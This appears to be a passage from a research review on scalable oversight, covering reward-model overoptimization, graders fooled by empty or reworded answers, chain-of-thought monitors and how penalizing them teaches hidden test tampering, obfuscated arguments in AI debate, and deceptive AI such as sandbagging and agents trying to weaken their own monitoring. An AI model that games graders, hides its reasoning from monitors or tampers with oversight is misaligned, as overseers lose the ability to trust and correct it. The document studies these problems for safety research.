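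One remedy is to help raters tell correct answers from incorrect ones, but asking them what would help may not work. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), people judged reasoning in several formats. They most often saw nonexistent mistakes in the format they most often picked as best for catching mistakes. Plain step-by-step reasoning gave the best results overall, but more people preferred a format that set out a plan first.

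Collecting ratings after the outcome is known, as in the second version of the shop chatbot, widens the gap more directly. Liang and colleagues found that this works even if a model simulates the outcome, as long as the simulation does not depend on what the chatbot told the customer. But the method requires an outcome that eventually shows whether the advice was right. A shopper soon finds out that a television lacks a feature, but a program with a rare bug may run for years before anyone learns that the reviewer should have rejected it.

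## Models trained against automatic graders and monitors

Developers who use an automatic grader to supply the reward during training usually pick one that agrees with people on a sample of ordinary answers. But training changes the model's answers, and they can drift towards ones the grader wrongly accepts, even if nobody has told the model to deceive.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

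Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this drift. To avoid paying for human labels, they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences, then optimized a language model against the smaller models using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the one the smaller reward model scores highest is selected.

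Either way, the imitation's score kept rising while the true score rose, peaked and fell. The true score R followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here d measures how far optimization has moved the model's answers from where they started. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α sets how quickly the true score improves at first, and β sets how strongly the imitation's errors reduce it.

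Take the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. The true score then peaks at d = α/2β = 2.

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from ten, even though the imitation's score would be more than twice as high, since that score grows roughly in proportion to d. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

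The "true" score in these experiments came from a model, so the experiments leave out any errors that human raters would have made. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and they warned against extrapolating to models that can.

### Graders that have the answer key

A model can fool an automatic grader even when the grader can compare its answer with the correct one, which should make grading much easier. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this by accident. In one of their training runs, the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and became stock phrases that announced a solution without giving one. The grader, Qwen2.5-72B, was given the correct answers and still marked these responses as right.

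The researchers then gave a range of graders ten responses with no content. The table shows the results alongside each grader's agreement with people on ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

| Grader | Agreement with people | Empty responses accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
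| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Multi-sub RM, a specialized 7B grader | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |

Qwen2.5-72B and Multi-sub RM agreed with people about equally often, but one accepted about 60 times as many empty responses as the other. Zhao and colleagues don't report false-acceptance rates for ordinary wrong answers, but Qwen2.5-72B judged 94.3% of answers correctly on a separate benchmark. If half the answers in that benchmark were wrong, it accepted at most 11.4% of the wrong ones. Anyone would reject an empty response at a glance, so these failures are weak evidence about how to mislead people. They do show that a grader that agrees closely with people on ordinary answers can still disagree sharply with them on the answers that training produces.

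Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, watched a similar failure develop. They fine-tuned a small model to recognize correct mathematical answers that a rule-based checker had rejected because of their format. Fine-tuning made it more accurate on ordinary answers. Their figures imply that it accepted only about 5% of the wrong ones. (Roughly 17 in every 100 of these answers were right. The grader accepted 62% of those, or 10.5, and 73% of everything it accepted was right, which leaves about 3.9 wrong acceptances among the other 83.)

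For about 450 steps of reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned grader's rewards stayed close to independent verdicts from GPT-4o. Then the rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's verdicts became less favorable. The model had learned to submit a single symbol or a long stretch of nonsense. Its best average score on mathematics tests was 55.6%, compared with 57.3% for a model trained with the grader before the grader was fine-tuned. The fine-tuned grader also accepted between 11% and 35% of the misleading responses that the researchers wrote themselves, depending on the kind of response.

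The original grader was vulnerable to many of the same responses, but the model in training never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model was too weak to find the vulnerabilities. A training run without exploitation is therefore poor evidence that a stronger model would not exploit the same grader.

Whether a model learns to exploit a checker's flaw also depends on how reliably the flaw earns reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment in which a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing a particular word. The trained model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. In the same experiment, the model did not learn to exploit a flaw that worked only half the time.

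### Rewarding the look of reasoning

Some graders, known as process reward models, score the steps of a solution instead of just the final answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on AIME competition problems, with such a grader's scores as the only reward. With one grader, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never passed 4%.

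To find out what the grader was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. So 43% of the gain (0.169 of 0.395) came from wording alone. They attribute the rest to content, but almost every answer was wrong, so the mathematics can't have improved much.

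Rewording ordinary solutions lowered scores by only about 0.02 on average, although that test used a larger version of the grader. Someone who tested only ordinary solutions could therefore have concluded that wording hardly affected scores.

Another grader looked for the first wrong step in a solution. The model stopped doing the mathematics and wrote a single sentence promising to solve the problem. That sentence contained no steps for the grader to mark wrong, so the model's score reached the maximum while its accuracy fell to zero.

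These problems were far too hard for the model, so the experiment is an extreme case of the incentive described earlier, in which a model that is often wrong gets more reward for being persuasive than for being accurate.

### Putting a monitor into the reward

A monitor looks for misconduct rather than judging quality. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a second model can read it for signs of cheating. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) for the finding that penalizing specific content in the reasoning during training pushes models to hide bad intentions rather than change their behaviour.

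For example, suppose a model gets 1 point if its code passes a task's tests. An honest attempt passes 20% of the time, while tampering with the tests always works. The monitor flags tampering 90% of the time if the model plans it in writing and 10% of the time if it doesn't, and the model loses 1 point for each flag.

| What the model does | Average reward, no penalty | Average reward, with penalty |
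|---|---|---|
| Attempts the task honestly | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Tampers and writes out the plan | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Tampers without writing out the plan | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Only the penalty gives the model a reason to hide its plan. Under it, honest work gets more reward than open tampering, but hidden tampering gets the most. Training could then cut the monitor's detection rate from 90% to 10% without reducing tampering, and a developer who counted only the flags would think tampering had nearly stopped.

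If the model can't tamper without first writing out a plan, the last row no longer applies and the penalty works as intended. This condition is becoming harder to rely on because, as Davies and Bearman note, some newer models can do much more without written reasoning.

Training can also affect a model's reasoning when the developer doesn't score it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that the same weights often produce both the reasoning and the final answer, so rewarding answers that look good may also make the reasoning look better than it should. The paper doesn't rule out supervising the reasoning directly, since this might lead models to reason more safely, and it calls for more research on the trade-off.

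### What helps, and what it costs

One remedy is to train the grader on responses it wrongly accepted. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They added them to the 160,000 ordinary examples used to train Multi-sub RM. The new 7B grader accepted 0.1% of the empty responses, and its judgments still matched people's about as well as before. But most of the improvement came from ordinary training as a grader. The Qwen model that both graders started from accepted 12.6% of the empty responses, and Multi-sub RM, trained without the fragments, accepted 1.1%.

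Zhao and colleagues didn't train a model against their new grader, but Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained one against a retrained judge. Retraining cut the average number of false acceptances during a run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen before. A new search still found responses that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Retraining takes fairly few resources, but developers have to keep doing it, much as OpenAI's verifiers needed new examples from each round's sneaky prover.

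Fresh human labels can serve the same purpose. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a reinforcement learning run into k stages, with a new reward model for each, raises the final true score by βd log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the stages' distances add up. Going from one stage to two adds as much as going from eight to sixteen, so each further gain of the same size requires more labelling than the last.

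It may also help to stop the grader from reasoning before it gives a verdict. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to have made Zhao and colleagues' grader, which outputs only yes or no, harder to exploit, and Huang and colleagues' grader, which writes out its reasoning first, easier to exploit. Huang and colleagues also trained a model against a grader that gives its verdict directly, and the rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. But when Zhao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B reason first and took a majority vote, it accepted 40.4% of the empty responses instead of 12.6%. The 72B version improved with the same change, though it still accepted half of them. A bare verdict also gives a human overseer no reasons to check.

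Larger graders cost more to run, and the evidence that they are safer is mixed. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true score peaked higher. But *HARVE* (2026) found that a 20-billion-parameter reward model did worse than several smaller ones on most types of exploit. Results also vary between studies of the same model. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of Zhao and colleagues' empty responses but only 1.2% of Huang and colleagues' misleading ones. The two teams used different prompts and responses, so neither figure describes the model in general.

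Changing only the prompt can greatly reduce how often a grader accepts empty responses. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, leaving the response and the correct answer, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of empty responses to grade-school mathematics problems fell from 87.6% to zero. The change helped much less on open-ended questions, where the rate fell from 62.3% to 50.1%.

Rule-based checkers, executable tests and formal proofs don't rely on a language model's judgement. When the rule-based checkers that Huang and colleagues tested accepted an answer, they were right more than 99% of the time, but they rejected 14% of correct answers. Having a small language model re-check the rejections raised the trained model's accuracy by 2.3 percentage points and increased training time by 25.7%. It also meant relying again on a grader that a stronger model might exploit.

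Gaps in code tests do not always do damage. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, incomplete tests inflated the training reward without lowering accuracy on other problems, and false acceptances did not increase over 800 training steps. In another, an automated procedure repaired 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60.

A formal proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original problem. One system translated answers into formal statements and tried to prove them, and 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct. The main limitation is that these methods cover few of the tasks people give AI systems.

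Developers can also keep some monitors out of training. A model then gets no direct reward for evading them, but the developer gives up a way to correct the behaviour they detect. The developer has to find and fix the cause instead, for example by repairing the tests that the model tampered with. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that even then, repairs guided by a monitor may, over successive training runs, select for reasoning that the monitor misses.

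Retraining a model until the monitor raises no alarm causes the same selection as the repeated attempts described at the start. If one training run in ten produces an honest model, and the monitor passes every honest model and 5% of the dishonest ones, then 31% of the models that pass are dishonest.

Companies have also struggled to keep graders from seeing models' reasoning. OpenAI found that graders had seen it during parts of training, including in 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its tests showed no measurable loss of monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, but describes a harmful effect that the tests could have missed. If the model mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader marked it down each time, this would happen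 in only about one training episode in 67,000. In a very large training run, that might still be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning those goals. The review puts the chance that training suppressed such warning signs at perhaps 3%.

Anthropic accidentally trained against the model's chain of thought (CoT) in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, this was at least the company's second such incident.

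## Arguments whose flaw no one can find

Developers can retrain a grader once someone finds an answer it wrongly accepted, and a debate can expose a lie if the opponent can say what is wrong with it. Both remedies work only if someone can find the error. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion in which every step looks plausible, and even an expert who knows the conclusion is false can't tell which step fails.

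### How the problem came up

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics problems. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so they probably couldn't work out the answers themselves. The researchers found several dishonest tactics and changed the rules to block them. For example, a debater might make a vague statement and decide later what it had meant, so the researchers let the opponent question the debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to that statement. They found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments.

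Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes nobody has published. A fast test shows that the number is composite without finding its factors, so both debaters know it has prime factors. The dishonest debater denies this, claiming that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater who could reliably say which would be able to factor the number. The dishonest debater can split the range again for whichever claim the debate turns to next.

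Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat a real debate. The honest debater might convince the judge that a flaw in a proof about the test would be much easier to find than a factor, so only the failure to find a flaw would be reassuring. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones. The researchers believed a debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied, including ones about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string.

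They give examples but no success rates, and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. In free-form debates the advantage was less clear, because a dishonest debater could also be vague or change the subject. The experiments are good evidence that people can build such arguments, but they don't show how often a judge would accept one.

### One false step in a hundred

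To defend a false claim F, a debater can pick a related statement A that is about as likely to be true as false. The debater then asserts that A is true, and that if A is true, F is true. Exactly one of these assertions is false. It is the first if A is false and the second if A is true, and the debater doesn't need to know which. With suitably chosen statements, the debater can split each assertion again so that still only one part is false. After seven rounds of splitting there are 128 steps, and each has a 99.2% chance of being true.

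Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of them is false, and the conclusion depends on all of them. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but not where the flaw is, so the debater's best estimate is that each step is 99% likely to be true. A judge who checks one step at random has a 1% chance of finding the flaw, and the honest debater can't improve that chance by suggesting a step. For a 95% chance of finding the flaw, the judge has to check 95 steps.

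The judge can't reject every argument like this, because a sound argument can look the same. A dishonest debater attacking a sound argument can also insist that there is a flaw somewhere while giving each step a 99% chance of being true. In both cases, one debater vouches for a long argument, the other claims to be sure it fails but can't say where, and any step the judge checks will almost certainly be true.

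Even checking every step of an argument may not show whether it is sound, because each check is another chance to reject a sound argument by mistake. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest physics arguments, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a step to side with the honest debater. They thought this was probably too much to expect of a judge.

An honest mistake can also stay hidden in a long argument, and mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years. But an honest author has no reason to arrange an argument so that many steps are each only slightly doubtful, and can help the overseer look for the mistake by saying which steps seemed shaky, redoing them, or deriving the result another way and checking where the two versions differ. A dishonest author would not do this willingly. Even a confession would not help much, since the dishonest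 author may not know which step is false either. For the same reason, a detector that looks for signs that a model disbelieves what it is writing might find nothing at any single step, even if the model knows that the conclusion is false.

The recipe also works when an author isn't sure whether the conclusion is true. So rewarding a model for arguments in which overseers find no flaw could conceivably produce obfuscated arguments even if the model has no intent to deceive, though nobody in these experiments trained a model to test this.

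### Writing out every step

Early theory about debate assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power, which would let the honest one find any flaw. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) instead require that the honest debater can win with a practical amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

In one protocol, a model writes out the whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. An opposing model reads it and points to a step it considers wrong, and people judge only that step, however long the argument is. This rules out obfuscation because the opponent can check every step, and finding a flaw among 100 steps takes at most 100 checks. However, the honest side must be able to produce the full argument and predict accurately what people would say about each step.

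A further condition is needed because people's verdicts can differ. Suppose a model is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes a study because of a flaw in its methods. The model has to estimate what share of people would agree about the flaw, say 75%. If the opponent objects, human raters judge the study, and the model wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

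A dishonest model could exploit that tolerance by making every estimate slightly wrong. The protocol therefore requires a limit, K, on how much these errors can add up. If no estimate is off by more than some small amount, the probability of the final answer may change by at most K times that amount. For the 100-step argument, K is 100, because lowering the probability of every step from 100% to 99.99% lowers the probability of the conclusion to about 99%. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the protocol saves work only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is 10 for this argument.

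The number of samples can be very large even though it doesn't grow. Even with K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million samples of human judgement on the disputed step (192 × 150² × ln 100). The researchers presumably chose these constants to make the proof simple, and a practical version would need far fewer samples.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little a judge has to read. If one debater writes down every intermediate result of a calculation with about a million logical operations, the judge needs only 23 bits, 20 to learn which operation the opponent disputes and three to check it. The same method works for any problem that debate can decide efficiently, and the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. But these theorems again assume all-powerful debaters. They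 limit the judge's work after someone has found the error, and obfuscation makes the error hard to find.

Writing everything out may also be impossible. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out, a model may reach an answer through a short calculation that would be too long for it to write out in a form humans can check. The debaters would then have to break the problem into parts and explore only some of them, which can let a dishonest debater hide a flaw.

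### Estimating instead of refuting

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short exploration but no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. A prover answers the question and breaks its claim into a few subclaims. An estimator gives the probability that each is true, taking into account how the subclaims depend on one another. The prover then picks a subclaim whose estimate it thinks is wrong, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down. After the last round, a person judges the remaining small claim.

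A single round on the 100-step argument shows why this helps. The estimator reports that exactly one step is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them, so it gives each step 99% and the conclusion 0%. The prover doesn't know where the flaw is either. If it picks a step and bets that 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 when the step is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. Its average gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0, so the estimator can reject the argument without finding the flaw.

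But a dishonest estimator could give the same numbers for an argument in which all 100 steps are true. Its estimate for the conclusion would then be off by 100 percentage points, while its estimate for each step would be off by at most one. An honest prover who challenged a step would gain only 0.01.

The protocol therefore works for an honest prover only if the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. The 100-step argument has ρ = 100, since a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certainly false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. Suppose 400 of 600 studies did. Removing the majority would require overturning 100 of the 400. If those 100 are chosen at random, each positive study has a one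 in four chance of being overturned, so ρ = 4.

The protocol has two guarantees:

- An honest prover that knows the answer to every subclaim and has a stable way of breaking down the problem earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average over d rounds, however powerful the estimator is.
- For any prover, some estimator with a limited amount of extra computing can hold the prover's average reward to about p/ρ^(d+1), where p is the share of questions the prover answers correctly.

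The second guarantee doesn't require stability. The estimator can defeat a prover's fragile argument whether or not the argument is sound. The drawback is that the protocol also rejects correct arguments that depend on every detail, such as many mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a formal proof checker for mathematical subclaims and debate for the rest.

Stability also determines how many debates training needs. Suppose a debate has six rounds and each claim rests on five subclaims. A judge who follows a random path through an obfuscated argument would reach a single flaw about once in 5^6, or 15,625, debates. If an honest prover can make each claim depend on a majority of five true subclaims, ρ is 5/3, and training needs on the order of (5/3)^6, or about 21, debates for a useful signal. Barnes and Christiano had noted that random checks are enough for an argument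 that fails only if it has many flaws. The new protocol also removes the incentive to make fragile arguments, without having to identify them first.

The computation the estimator needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten, so each round can have only a few. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its procedure for building one can't be run in practice because each step requires knowing the true answers. Whether ordinary training would find such an estimator is an open question.

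This setup also reverses the order of commitment in the prover-verifier game. The prover commits first, because the proof builds an estimator to counter a particular prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always trains against a strong response.

An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. That version defined stability using conditional probabilities. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the problem and used the probabilities of individual subclaims instead. The guarantees above come from the July 2026 version. They hold on average over many questions, so even a well-trained prover could win with a wrong answer to a particular question.

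### Checking one model without an opponent

Debate assumes that one of the two models argues for the truth and is about as capable as the other. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt this assumption in *How to Avoid Debate* and design protocols that need only one model, which may be dishonest.

The model carries out the whole computation and commits to a record of every question that required human judgement, along with the answer. It then proves by standard methods that the conclusion follows from those answers. The verifier asks real people a random sample of the questions and rejects the conclusion if any answer differs from the record.

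This can't work for every computation. If the conclusion depends on every answer being right, a dishonest model needs to change only one, and the verifier would have to check nearly all of them to have a good chance of finding it. Chen, Kalai and Xi therefore require robustness, which means the conclusion must stay the same even if up to a certain share of the answers are wrong. A dishonest model must then give many wrong answers to reach a false conclusion, and a small random sample will probably include one. The table shows how many random checks give a 95% chance of finding a wrong answer.

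| Wrong answers needed for a false conclusion | Checks among 100 answers | Checks among 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| One | 95 | 9,500 |
| 10% | 25 | 29 |
| 30% | 9 | 9 |

The model must not be able to change its record after it learns which answers the verifier will check. One version of the protocol uses cryptography to prevent this. The verifier's work then depends mainly on the length of the input and the number of checks, but the guarantee covers only models that can't break the cryptography. Another version's guarantee holds even against a model with unlimited computing power, but the verifier's work can grow with the number of judgements in the argument.

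*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this trade-off by using the overseer's control over the computer on which a model runs. The verifier saves the model's state once the model has fixed its record, then restores that state before each question, so the model can't remember previous questions or adapt its answers to them. Apart from one-time preparation, the verifier's work again depends mainly on the length of the input and output and the number of checks. The honest model's work grows only in proportion to the size of the original computation. The guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere the verifier does not restore, which would be a serious risk for an agent with access to files or the internet.

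These protocols handle fragile arguments less safely than prover-estimator debate does. Suppose a verifier believes that a 100-answer argument can withstand 10% wrong answers and therefore checks only 25, but the conclusion depends on every answer. A dishonest model could change one answer and pass 75% of the time. In prover-estimator debate, an honest prover loses its reward if its argument is unstable, whereas in these protocols a verifier that wrongly believes an argument is robust can accept a false conclusion.

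### What people have tested

Barnes and Christiano found obfuscated arguments in experiments with human debaters. The protocols' guarantees are theorems, and the papers that introduce the protocols include no tests on language models. The debates between language models described earlier did not use these protocols. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used Lean to check the main theorem for disputed human judgements. This confirms the mathematics of a slightly different version of the protocol, but does not show that models or people meet its assumptions.

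Only Guan and colleagues ran their protocol, and they used a small image classifier in place of human judgement. The classifier predicts a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The computation runs the classifier on many random sets of six pixels and determines whether a majority of the predictions support a given digit. As the number of predictions rose from 256 to 67 million, the median number the verifier checked per image stayed between 74 and 80. At the largest size, the verifier took about an eighth of the time needed to run the computation directly, while the prover took about 60 times as long.

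The results show that the protocol runs and that the resources it needs grow as predicted. The reported runs used honest provers, so they provide no evidence about deception. The researchers also selected images for which the majority was fairly robust, and they note that the verifier could have estimated the majority from a similar number of guesses without a prover.

For experiments with language models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest giving the two debaters different jobs and having both estimate the probability of each step, for example from the probabilities a model assigns to "yes" and "no". The theorems don't establish how often trained models produce obfuscated arguments or how often an estimator wrongly defeats sound ones, but an experiment like this could measure both.

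How useful the protocols would be also depends on how many important arguments are robust. Chen, Kalai and Xi consider robustness a natural requirement when people supply the answers, since a conclusion that one human error can overturn isn't very meaningful. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough to check in this way.

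Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest that redundancy could make more tasks robust, for instance by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This reduces ordinary human error, but it doesn't make an all-or-nothing argument robust in the way their protocol requires. If five people answer each of 100 questions, three wrong answers out of 500 (0.6%) are enough to change one majority and with it the conclusion. With one person per question, it takes one wrong answer out of 100 (1%). Many safety claims are also all-or-nothing. For example, a program with 100 functions is secure only if none of them contains an exploitable bug, so a saboteur has to plant only one.

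## From staged deception to deceptive AI systems

In nearly all the experiments so far, a researcher either asked for the wrong output or designed the reward that produced it. An AI system that deceives people for reasons of its own might behave differently. To get from the experiments to such a system takes an argument with four premises:

1. A deceptive system gains when an overseer accepts a wrong output.
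2. It therefore looks for outputs that will pass.
3. The adversaries in the experiments approximate that search.
4. Real overseers resemble the ones in the experiments.

Each of the four assumptions holds only in part. If they held fully, the measured false-acceptance rates would be a fair guide to how often a deceptive system would succeed.

### What a deceptive system gains

The claim that a deceiver gains when its output is accepted is nearly true by definition. *AI Deception* includes a benefit to the sender in its functional definition of deception. This benefit separates deception from hallucination, in which a model makes something up because it can't do better and gains nothing when someone believes it.

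But the definition covers more than wrong outputs, because it compares the receiver's belief with the sender's belief rather than with the facts. If a model presents a proof as sound while believing it is broken, that can count as deception even if the proof is correct. A false-acceptance rate would not include this case.

A system can also gain by failing a test. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a model that deliberately does badly because it reasons that a poor result makes its developer more likely to deploy it. The overseer correctly marks the answers wrong but still forms a false belief about what the model can do. The experiments with sneaky provers, planted bugs and dishonest advisers provide no evidence about this kind of deception.

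### Whether it looks for what will pass

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators passively, through the shape of its body. An opossum that plays dead is reacting to a threat by instinct, and a dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably doing something similar to the dog. A bluffing poker player, by contrast, acts on a belief about what the opponent will conclude and would act differently if that belief changed.

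Only the poker player works out what will deceive while acting. In the other cases, the deceptive behavior came from earlier evolution or training. This difference may matter little against a checker that never changes, since a habit trained against it can work as well as a plan. It matters when the overseer changes methods, because a bluffer will try something else, while a dog that has only learned a habit will keep whining at an owner who no longer believes it. OpenAI's sneaky prover needed a new round of training to get past each new verifier, so it is a poor model of a deceiver that can adapt during a single conversation.

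There is some evidence that current models look for ways past their overseers. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article, OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to alter records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. The agents were open about this in their written reasoning, and the independent evaluator METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with that reasoning. These agents were trying to change what the overseer could see instead of choosing an output that would pass. None of the prover-verifier experiments allowed such interference.

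### How close staged adversaries come

Many of the staged adversaries were weak. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* that one monitor performed far better against merely prompted attacks than against attacks that researchers had optimized. Gao et al. and Huang et al. also suspected that their models were too weak to exploit flaws that a stronger model would find.

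Unlike an adviser with an assigned role, a real deceiver could also choose when to cheat. Smith and colleagues describe a system that is helpful throughout testing and turns against its developer only after deployment.

Researchers often argue, as Smith and colleagues note, that a sufficiently capable schemer would be extremely hard to tell from an honest model by its behaviour. Most of the trained adversaries, however, were small models, and the strongest adversaries, such as Sonnet 4.6, were prompted rather than trained. No experiment has trained a current frontier model at length to get wrong answers accepted.

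The experiments also made the adversary's job too easy. Kim and Lee gave their sneaky models the right answer, and Sedoc and colleagues gave it to Sonnet. A real deceiver would have to work out the answer first, and it may be unable to identify the wrong ones on questions at the edge of its ability.

OpenAI's attackers also trained for up to 8,000 steps against a fixed verifier and received a numerical score for every solution. A deployed system would rarely get so much feedback, because an overseer who catches one deliberate falsehood has a reason to investigate and may retrain the model or switch it off. But developers can unintentionally give a model the same feedback if they include a monitor's verdicts in the training reward.

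### Which overseers the experiments resemble

Kirchner and colleagues gave their raters 45 seconds and no calculator. Khan and colleagues' judges could not read the story, and Mahmud's reviewers could not run the chip designs. Chandna and colleagues point out that companies can equip their reviewers better. A reviewer with an afternoon and a working test environment would presumably catch many errors that these overseers missed.

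An AI agent's overseer is typically another AI model rather than a person. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how one frontier model usually reviews another's actions and written reasoning, alongside ordinary security and network monitoring. This overseer has far more ability and information than OpenAI's small verifier, so results from small verifiers may make today's monitoring look worse than it is.

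The false-acceptance rates measured in these experiments could also easily be too low for people using a chatbot that is usually right. Raters who know that about half the solutions are wrong have more reason than these users to check each one carefully, and Recchia and colleagues' participants tended to trust GPT-4 even when it was wrong.

### A small share of outputs can supply many of the errors

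Even if deliberate errors are rare, they can make up a large share of the errors an overseer accepts. Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 outputs, of which 990 are honest attempts and 10 are deliberately wrong. Of the honest attempts, 10% are wrong, and the overseer accepts 5% of those errors. The overseer accepts 40% of the deliberately wrong outputs.

The overseer accepts about 5 of the 99 mistakes in the honest attempts and 4 of the deliberate errors. So 1% of the outputs accounts for 4 of the about 9 accepted errors, or about 45%. These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in a deployed system. The table changes one rate at a time.

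| Version of the example | Honest mistakes accepted | Deliberate errors accepted | Deliberate share of accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 4.95 | 4.0 | 45% |
| Overseer accepts 5% of deliberate errors | 4.95 | 0.5 | 9% |
| Overseer accepts 8% of deliberate errors | 4.95 | 0.8 | 14% |
| Only 2% of honest attempts are wrong | 0.99 | 4.0 | 80% |
| 100 of the 1,000 outputs are deliberately wrong | 4.50 | 40.0 | 90% |

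Deliberate errors are overrepresented among accepted errors even when the overseer catches them as often as honest mistakes, because all the deliberate outputs are wrong and only a tenth of the honest ones are. They become more overrepresented if they are also harder to catch. In the original example, the overseer is eight times as likely to accept a deliberate error as an honest mistake. If it accepted 8% of deliberate errors instead, it would be 1.6 times as likely, which is close to the increases that Wen and colleagues found among people and Chen and colleagues found with their critic. If those ratios carried over, the deliberate share of accepted errors would be nearer 14% than 45%.

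A more accurate model makes the imbalance worse. When honest attempts go wrong only 2% of the time, the overseer accepts about 5 errors instead of 9, but four out of five are now deliberate. An audit that used only honest mistakes would still report a 5% false-acceptance rate and miss the main source of the remaining errors. The table also counts all errors equally, although a deceiver would presumably choose the ones that best served its aims.

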